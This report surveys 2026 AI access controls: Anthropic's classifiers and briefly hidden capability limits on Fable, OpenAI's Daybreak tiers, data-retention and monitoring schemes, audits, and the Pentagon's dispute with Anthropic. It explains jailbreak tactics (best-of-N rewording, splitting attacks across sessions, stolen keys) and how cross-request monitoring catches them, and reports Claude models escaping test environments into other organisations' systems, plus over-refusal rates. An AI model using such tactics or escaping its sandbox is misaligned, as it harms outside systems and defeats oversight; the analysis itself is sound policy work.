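In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology exam, and could give clinicians more support. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use Fable for their research.

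Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity safeguards in late June, after a reported bypass, by adding a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by about 60%. This was partly because Anthropic began to let the public model look for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 still redirected requests for penetration testing, exploit writing, and searches for flaws in compiled programs whose source code isn't available.

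Anthropic did not say how much of the 60% came from a better classifier and how much from a change of policy. A better classifier can tell more of the harmless requests from the harmful ones, which helps users without reducing safety. Changing the policy may also be sensible, but it is a different kind of improvement because it allows some requests that the developer used to consider too risky.

In June, Fable would probably have declined if the engineer at the hospital software firm had asked it to look for flaws in the firm's code. By September it could find them, but the engineer still needed approval to have a Claude model of this class show that an attacker could exploit one.

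### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that took effect without telling users. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would give weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported for Fortune that the backlash began within hours of the June 9 launch.

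Under the original wording, which Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations as it worked, or apply a small extra piece of training. Fable would not fall back to another model. The company estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those small percentages imply a lot of interference for the organisations concerned. If all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send many more requests than average, so the real share may have been lower.

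Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company said it worried that Fable could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and that the developers most willing to break the terms would gain the most.

Critics objected to the policy for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to having his access to the best tools for his work taken away in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to, so its lead would grow.

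The secrecy was probably the worst part for researchers. Someone who gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that their idea doesn't work, rather than switching to another model as they could after a refusal. Nobody could check whether they were among the 0.03% affected.

Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days, admitting that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) credits the news to Maxwell Zeff of Wired and reproduces the company's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, so the company could launch sooner and with very few false positives.

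When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it accepted a wider safety margin than it had needed while the safeguard was hidden, and warned that users might now see more false positives. From that week, flagged requests about AI development went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity requests did, and API users received a reason for the refusal.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* noted that the restriction itself stayed. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but called the secrecy a serious mistake. The reversal addresses Lambert's complaint about underhandedness but not Howard's, since Anthropic can still use the model for work that it blocks for its competitors.

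### Where the safeguards show up in test scores

If Fable and Mythos are the same model, any real gap between their test scores should come from the safeguards. Anthropic publishes one table for the 5.2 versions, with the scores for Fable unless it notes otherwise. It adds a score for Mythos where the safeguards on Fable intervened. A selection:

| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
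| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 49.1% | No separate score |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 89.3% | No separate score |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 74.2% | No separate score |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| CyScenarioBench | Cybersecurity | Not given | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery | Cybersecurity | Not given | 89.6% |
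| De novo binder design | Designing proteins | Not given | 85.1% |

Approval appears to make no difference for coding, office work or operating a computer. The gap between public and approved users on the scientific research test is 0.7 percentage points. This could easily be chance, because Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on this test for the 5.1 generation.

The table has no score for the public model in the last three rows, where the safeguards matter most. It shows how Mythos performs in cybersecurity but not what performance a Fable customer would get. The Opus 5.5 scores in those rows can't substitute for the missing ones because Anthropic measured them with the safeguards off.

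The 5.1 versions provide a clearer comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. This gap on ordinary-looking coding work suggests that the safeguards also affect people who don't work in security.

The measured size of such a gap also depends on the scoring. When the safeguards intervened on Fable 5.1, Anthropic usually let an Opus model finish the task and counted the result, but on OSWorld 2.0 it scored the task as zero. Counting the Opus result is closer to what someone using the Claude apps experiences, while scoring a zero is closer to what happens to a developer who has not set up the fallback.

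*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in June, argued that these safeguards make it impossible for outsiders to measure Fable 5 directly. A score without the classifiers applies to a model that the public can't use, and a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. The article recommended that evaluators report the performance developers can count on in practice as well as the peak score. That seems right, though evaluators would also need to state when they measured it.

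### OpenAI's test of advanced requests

OpenAI removes its safeguards in two stages. Its public models have automated screening, much like the classifiers on Fable, and approval for Daybreak Blue removes that screening for some models. These models still refuse some requests because of their training. To change that, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, based on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and offers it through Daybreak Red. OpenAI's most permissive option therefore has different weights from its public models, whereas Anthropic's is the public model with fewer classifiers.

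OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reported how often each option completed a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login, or gaining extra permissions on a system.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
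| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the automated screening raised completion by only half a percentage point (first two rows), so the model's own refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking on these requests. The test consisted of the attack-related work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so the result does not show that Blue is useless. A fair test of Blue would use everyday defensive requests, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for those.

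In the test, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two in five requests, even though it was OpenAI's specialist model. This helps to explain why security researchers had told the company that the model kept refusing them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

The test measures how often a model complies with requests, so a model could comply with 95% of them and still get many wrong. OpenAI wrote the requests, did not say how many there were, and had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, so outsiders cannot tell how well the figure would apply to their own work.

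A high score also doesn't mean that the model is good at telling defenders from attackers. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, and the other three options refused. A penetration tester might need this program for a job, but it would be just as useful to a thief. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations to keep thieves out, so the 95% score is good news only if those measures work.

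OpenAI's tests of skill had more mixed results. On the ExploitGym benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which is harder, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Sol also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. A firm with access to both might sensibly use Sol for most of its work and switch to the Cyber model when Sol refuses.

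### Reduced refusals by tier

OpenAI has released several models since that test, and the tier a user needs has changed with them. OpenAI listed the following in its current help page:

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
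| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-5.5-Cyber remains only for customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API in February 2027.

Blue has less effect on the newer models. A user with Blue alone gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as someone who never applied. Since individuals can apply only for Blue, an independent researcher who passes every check normally has to choose between the newest model with standard safeguards and an older one with looser ones. OpenAI doesn't explain the change on the page, but it probably reflects how capable the newer models are. According to Axios, the company delayed Astra in August after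 the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests.

Red reduces refusals, but some safeguards can still apply, and OpenAI asks users to contact support if Red seems to be blocking clearly defensive work. The 95.0% figure applies only to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's page gives no completion rates for the GPT-6 models, so it doesn't show how much difference Red makes on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Results without free prompting

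Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, now runs on Mythos 5.2. It gives customers findings from Mythos without letting them prompt the model. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use the scanner once an administrator turns it on.

According to Anthropic, each finding includes a standard category for the type of flaw, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. The user can then work on the fix in Claude Code, which uses whichever models the organisation already has but doesn't offer Mythos. A person must review and approve every patch.

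Output-only access reduces risk because the user chooses only the code, and Anthropic sets the task in advance. An attacker therefore can't rephrase a request, ask follow-up questions or build up an attack in stages.

Some risk remains, because a report of a flaw also shows the reader where to attack. Someone could scan another organisation's code, then use a different tool to write an exploit based on the findings. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, but does not explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone can copy it into a repository.

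The safeguards also restrict defenders. The hospital software firm's engineer would learn that the code has a flaw and see Mythos's severity rating, but could not get Mythos to demonstrate the attack. Many firms don't need the demonstration, since they mainly want the flaw fixed. A team with hundreds of findings might miss it more, because working exploits show which flaws are real and which to fix first.

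The security tools that Anthropic's partners are building on Mythos follow the same approach, and both Anthropic and the partner check that the model stays within its task. OpenAI similarly lets companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their security products and services.

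## Logging, data retention and review as conditions of use

A firm can pass every identity check and ask only questions that no classifier would block, but still be unable to use a model because someone will store a copy of the exchange. In the count of users, storage affects t, the share of approved users who accept the audit and supply terms. Much of the argument over storage in 2026 was about Anthropic's requirement to store exchanges with its strongest models for 30 days, and what would replace it.

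### What one request does not reveal

Real-time classifiers mostly judge one exchange at a time, and some attacks look harmless when viewed that way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user keeps rewording a request until one version gets through. Each version might pass for an oddly worded question, but the attack is plain when hundreds of them are viewed together.

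An attacker can also split a job into parts that each look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many defenders ask each of these questions, but the combination is more worrying.

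Misuse through stolen accounts is even harder to detect. Anthropic has seen criminals misuse its business customers' credentials, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. Only a change from the account's usual behaviour reveals the theft, and detecting that change requires a record of earlier activity.

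A little probability shows how much a record can add. Let L be how many times likelier a certain kind of request is to come from an attacker's account than from an honest one. After n such requests, the odds that the account is an attacker's are:

odds after n requests = starting odds × Lⁿ

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that attackers control 1 in 10,000 accounts and that an attacker's account is three times as likely as any other to send a given suspicious request. One such request raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker to about 0.03%, which is far too low to act on. Five raise it to about 2%, and ten to about 86%. A system that deletes everything after each request can't combine this evidence, so the probability it calculates never exceeds about 0.03%.

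The formula assumes that the requests are independent pieces of evidence, which they usually aren't. An honest penetration tester may well send all ten in an afternoon, so the true probability would be lower than 86%. Someone who knows what the tester is working on would have to review the case.

The length of the record also matters. If an attacker sends one of these requests every ten days, a 30-day record holds only about three, and the probability stays below 0.3%. A longer record would catch attackers who wait longer between requests, but it would also hold more of everyone else's confidential work.

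A provider could keep only a running score for each account and delete the text, which would protect privacy much better. However, nobody could then check whether a high score was a mistake, or search old traffic for a type of attack that researchers discovered later. The two companies' later designs are different attempts to get the benefits of the text without the provider holding it.

### The 30-day rule

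Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. It applies to what the company calls Covered Models, meaning models capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Customers can still use earlier models under their existing agreements.

Most users would not have noticed the rule, because Anthropic already stored exchanges with people on its consumer plans and with businesses without special terms. It affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to turn on storage wherever they wanted to use a Covered Model.

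A firm that connects directly to Anthropic can enable storage in one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others. On Microsoft Foundry, it needs a separate subscription to do this. The hospital software firm from the earlier example could ask Fable about its own code in one workspace and use an Opus model in another for support tickets that mention patients. This works only if employees reliably keep the two kinds of work apart, which is hard for a busy support team.

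In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

There are strong reasons to keep some record, but much weaker ones for keeping it for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic argues it needs data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't argue that detection requires exactly 30 days. The 30-day period is probably a compromise between how long investigators would like to keep data and how long customers would tolerate.

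### Why regulated firms objected

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the fullest account of the objections. Businesses generally accepted that stored records help to catch misuse, but many, especially in regulated industries, still found it difficult to use a model on those terms. They gave two main reasons.

One objection was the work of adding another company that holds sensitive data. A bank may have to tell all its customers about the new supplier and update its contracts with them. It must also satisfy its own rules on storing and auditing such data. This objection is weaker on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, where the copies stay with a cloud provider the customer already uses.

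The other was that an Anthropic employee might read the text. Rules often limit who may see legally privileged documents, information that could move a share price, or reports of drug side effects. A reviewer at an AI company lacks the training and clearance that a law firm's own staff have to read its clients' files. Anthropic's reviewers would read very few exchanges, but that would do little to reassure a client whose file was among them.

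Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is too strong as a general statement, because the GDPR restricts how companies store personal data but allows them to store it for a month if they have a lawful reason and a suitable contract.

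The situation is similar for American health data. Anthropic's policy is to direct customers that have signed a business associate agreement, the contract US health privacy law requires of suppliers handling patient records, to a list of configurations that can use Covered Models. So a hospital may be able to use Fable, though perhaps not through its preferred product. For many firms, "unable to adopt" probably meant that the lawyers needed months or that the work was not worth the trouble.

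### What Microsoft restricted

Microsoft is the clearest case of an organisation limiting its own use. It was restricting employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the new storage terms. The Verge first reported this, and Reuters relayed the story on June 10, the day after the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

According to The Free Press Journal, the restriction applied to the menu from which Microsoft employees choose a model in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. This was narrower than some headlines implied. Engineers lost access to the newest Claude model there but could still use all the others, including the previous one, because those ran under zero data retention.

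Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft worried employees might accidentally share confidential information, and that Anthropic could keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. A cautious lawyer would go by the longer figure, because even a harmless exchange about unreleased Windows code could trigger a flag, particularly with classifiers as broad as they were in June.

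At the same time, Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to customers of Foundry, its own AI platform, and recommending it for building autonomous agents. It could do so without hypocrisy. Its lawyers were judging the model's terms as a buyer, and a seller can offer a product with its terms attached and leave that judgment to each customer.

The June reports do not include the outcome of the legal review and cover only the first days of the restriction. On June 12, the US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, so the storage rule had no practical effect during the suspension.

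### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a replacement on September 1, together with Fable 5.1. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) still depend on stored records, but the customer can hold them. A request from a customer using all of the new options would go through these steps:

1. The model answers, with the usual classifiers running.
2. A record of the exchange goes into the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules.
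3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records. They look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen credentials.
4. If they find something, a flag goes to the customer's staff, who investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the exchange.

The customer can choose its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review independently of one another. Anthropic does not charge for these options, but the customer's cloud provider will charge for storing and moving the data.

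Giving alerts to the customer can improve the review as well as protect privacy. When the ten suspicious requests come from a penetration tester, the tester's employer can see from its calendar that a test was due that week, while Anthropic would have to guess. But the customer then has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security warned security chiefs. A large bank has people watching for alerts all night, while a software firm with 40 employees may have one person, who doesn't read them until Monday.

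The design also relies on the customer being honest. If a criminal group gets approval through a front company, the warning goes to the criminals. Someone on a security team could likewise dismiss an alert about their own activity. Identity checks and the real-time classifiers still offer some protection, and large banks are unlikely to be criminal fronts, but this kind of monitoring seems better suited to catching thieves who steal a customer's account than customers who are themselves malicious.

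When it launched the system, Anthropic described it as giving "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That description is fair if the worry is that Anthropic's staff will read the data, but less so if the worry is that a record exists at all. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had already made this distinction in August, when reports of the plan first came out. A court can order a company to hand over logs from its own storage, and an intruder can steal them. Many companies already log their employees' use of AI, so the extra exposure for them is small.

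Anthropic has left some important details out of its announcement:

- It does not say where the analysis runs. To read an encrypted record, a system needs permission to decrypt it, so the customer would want to know whether this happens inside its own cloud account or on Anthropic's machines.
- It gives no length for the rolling window. The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies, which leaves it unclear whether a bank could choose a week.
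- It does not explain what happens when a customer ignores a serious alert.

### The temporary exception and the rollout

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their internal business applications. The exception covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but not Mythos, despite the headline of Willing's article. Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to this traffic, and the company can withdraw the exception at any time.

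This was a bigger concession than EFS itself. In August, Anthropic was still calling stored records essential. In September, it let some customers go without them, including the kind of business whose stolen credentials had partly prompted the rule. Anthropic probably judged that a few months of weaker detection at well-known companies was an acceptable risk. It was probably also worried about losing those companies to OpenAI, which had announced its own scheme less than two weeks earlier.

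OpenAI's announcement can't have been the origin of EFS, however. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote the day after it that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on keeping the data in infrastructure the customers own. Work on that scale must have started before OpenAI's announcement, although competition may have led Anthropic to announce EFS sooner.

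EFS reached customers in late November. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the system as in public beta. Customers can therefore start using it, but Anthropic has not yet declared it finished, and cautious banks often wait for that.

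### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI, by contrast, promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across related interactions. It is for eligible business and API customers. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans keep their existing data settings.

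In one version, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI counts this as zero data retention. In the other, which was still in development in August, OpenAI stores the text but the customer holds the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys, so they cannot read the text.

OpenAI's design differs from Anthropic's in how it handles warnings. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. If the customer disagrees with the decision, it can check its own records and choose to show OpenAI the relevant ones.

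This deals better with a dishonest customer, because the front company's alerts also reach OpenAI. The drawback is that OpenAI might cut off a hospital based on a category and a severity rating, without having seen anything the hospital's staff wrote. The hospital would then have to accept the decision or disclose some of the confidential text to get its service back.

Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because US law requires the company to report apparent cases.

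Analysts worried more about checking the system than about building it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from a Chinese trade outlet, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who observed that security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. He argued that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, so the disagreement was over how much original text anyone needs to keep besides the signal. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. He spoke before Anthropic announced EFS, which moved its position much closer to OpenAI's.

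OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Later news coverage does not seem to mention either. Until OpenAI publishes the details, customers cannot tell where the analysis runs, what data the system retains between requests, or how often it raises false alarms.

The table sets the three arrangements side by side.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
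|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | Prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Activity data, analysed over a rolling window | Prompts and outputs from related interactions |
| Where | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who sees a warning | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity |
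| Who can cut off service | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic, but on what evidence is unclear | OpenAI, using the short signal |
| Main missing detail | Why 30 days | Where the analysis runs and how long the window is | Where the analysis runs and what the system remembers |
| Latest known status | In force since June 9 | Public beta since late November | In testing with early customers in August |

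Under all of these arrangements, the provider's computers process the text of a prompt to answer it, because any hosted model requires this. The arrangements differ in what happens to the text afterwards. A firm that cannot let the text leave its own machines would need a model it can download.

### How much the terms limit use

Firm evidence that storage rules keep businesses from using the best models is limited, though many people believe they do. Most of that evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the issue.

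Microsoft is the only named organisation documented to have limited its use for this reason. Willing's article mentions "companies like Microsoft" and whole industries that could not adopt the models, but it names no other company. There were surely others, but a bank that decides against a product has no reason to announce it, so the shortage of public refusals doesn't show that refusals were rare.

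Anthropic's announcement of EFS includes many customer testimonials. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, says the bank can keep its logs in its own environment under its own keys while Anthropic operates the detection. Stripe says EFS will let it use the Covered Models while keeping its logs in its own Amazon account. One unnamed firm says the safeguards let it use AI in parts of the business where it could not before, which is the closest any of the testimonials comes to describing a real limit.

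Anthropic chose and published these statements, and many come from companies that helped design the system or sell products built on Claude. They are decent evidence of what large customers want. They give no figures for how many projects the old rule stopped, and most were made before the system was available, so those can't describe its effects. Anthropic talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, but Help Net Security rightly called this feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers and not a survey of the market.

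Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CBINEWS that privacy-preserving designs could make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, depending on how companies implement the designs. This was a forecast about systems that hardly anyone had used.

Anthropic's behaviour is probably better evidence of how the storage rule affected its business than anything people have said. The company believed in the rule strongly enough to accept some damage to its business, yet less than three months after imposing it, Anthropic fully exempted eligible customers from storage and offered a new system free of charge. A company would be unlikely to do that if only a handful of customers objected, unless they were very large. This suggests that the rule lost Anthropic a good deal of valuable business, though it doesn't show how much.

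Even good usage figures might not settle the question. Anthropic released a better model on the same day that it relaxed the storage terms. The new model cost an estimated 25% less for typical work and interrupted coding sessions for cybersecurity reasons much less often. If banks used Fable more in September than in August, any of these changes could explain the increase. It would be more useful to compare organisations that had zero data retention before June with similar organisations that never had it, and to see how many in the first group turned on storage for at least one workspace.

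Such a comparison would also have to count the work firms give a model, as well as the number of firms using it. Microsoft's employees went on using Claude, and a firm can use Fable for public documents while keeping it away from client files. In the invented count of 10,000 security teams, raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 added 540 users. But much of the gain might come from teams that already use the model and could then give it their most sensitive work, which a count of users would not include.

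### Auditing the provider

All of these systems monitor users. A customer may reasonably ask who checks how the provider handles data and, as a separate matter, who checks whether its models and safeguards are safe.

Eligible organisations can already get logs that show when an Anthropic reviewer has read one of their stored exchanges. Willing lists other questions a buyer should ask, including whether the provider keeps metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities could reach the servers. A promise not to store prompts does not settle these questions. An independent audit would be especially useful for EFS and Private Safety Processing, because customers have to trust that the automated analysis releases nothing except the alert.

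The best-known commitment to outside audits in 2026 concerns safety instead. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (early reports listed the last as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

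- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

Logs of customers' prompts would not have caught several incidents that happened during providers' own testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from its test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. The providers were running the models themselves, so somebody outside each company needs to be able to examine its conduct.

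The original accord had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

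These commitments are voluntary and create no new legal duty, although Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and customers might not learn the auditor's findings for a long time, if ever.

Auditors have complained that the accord leaves their role too vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, argued that a credible market for audits protects the public and also protects careful auditors from cheaper rivals who do the job badly. Both writers have a commercial interest, since Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind, but their complaint is reasonable. An AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their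 accounts, but financial auditors also work under detailed legal standards and a regulator that can punish them.

OpenAI has begun a pilot that gives a better idea of what a serious outside examination could involve. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes how four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk to employees. Rules cover conflicts of interest, how disputes are settled and when the assessors may publish. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is loose enough that work like this might count towards the December deadline.

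A safety audit of this sort would not necessarily help Microsoft's lawyers or a bank's compliance team. An auditor could find that a company's models never break out of their test environments but not check who can read a customer's prompts. Firms that held back from using Fable over confidentiality would need an auditor to examine the storage system, and the accord's published commitments do not mention customer data.

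## Where a model comes from and who supplies it

A buyer may accept a model's identity checks, safeguards and logging terms but still refuse it because of the company behind it. In the count of users, this too lowers t, which covers the choice of supplier and platform. Provenance, meaning where a model comes from and whose hands it has passed through, breaks down into four questions:

1. Who developed the model?
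2. What did it learn from, and did its developer distil it from another company's model?
3. Is this copy exactly what the developer made?
4. Which companies stand between the developer and the user?

In 2026, the biggest dispute over a model developer's identity concerned an American company. Before then, people in Washington had asked who developed a model mostly when they were worried about China.

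### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good working relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public version. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

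In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave the company until February 27, 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude on national security grounds.

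Anthropic refused on February 26. The government responded with four measures, which differed a good deal in whom they bound.

| Measure | What it forbade | Whom it bound | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, February 27 | Any use of Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies | All federal agencies | Ruled unlawful on August 27 |
| Hegseth's directive, February 27 | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence | All companies doing business with the military | Ruled unlawful on August 27 |
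| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supplying Claude for national security systems | The Pentagon and contractors on those systems | Ruled unlawful on August 27 |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Supplying Claude for the Pentagon purchases that this Act covers | The Pentagon and its contractors in that work | Upheld on September 25 and in force |

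In April, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the designation, which is still in force, bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but lets them use it elsewhere. Suppose the hospital software firm from the earlier examples also sells to military hospitals. It could use Claude on software for its civilian customers. But if both kinds of customer get the same code, the firm can't easily separate the work and may find it simpler to stop using Claude.

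### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Congress assigned cases under the 2018 Act to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results on much the same events, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic did not fit this description. The 2018 Act is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court read it to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It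 did not disagree with Lin's reading of Section 3252.

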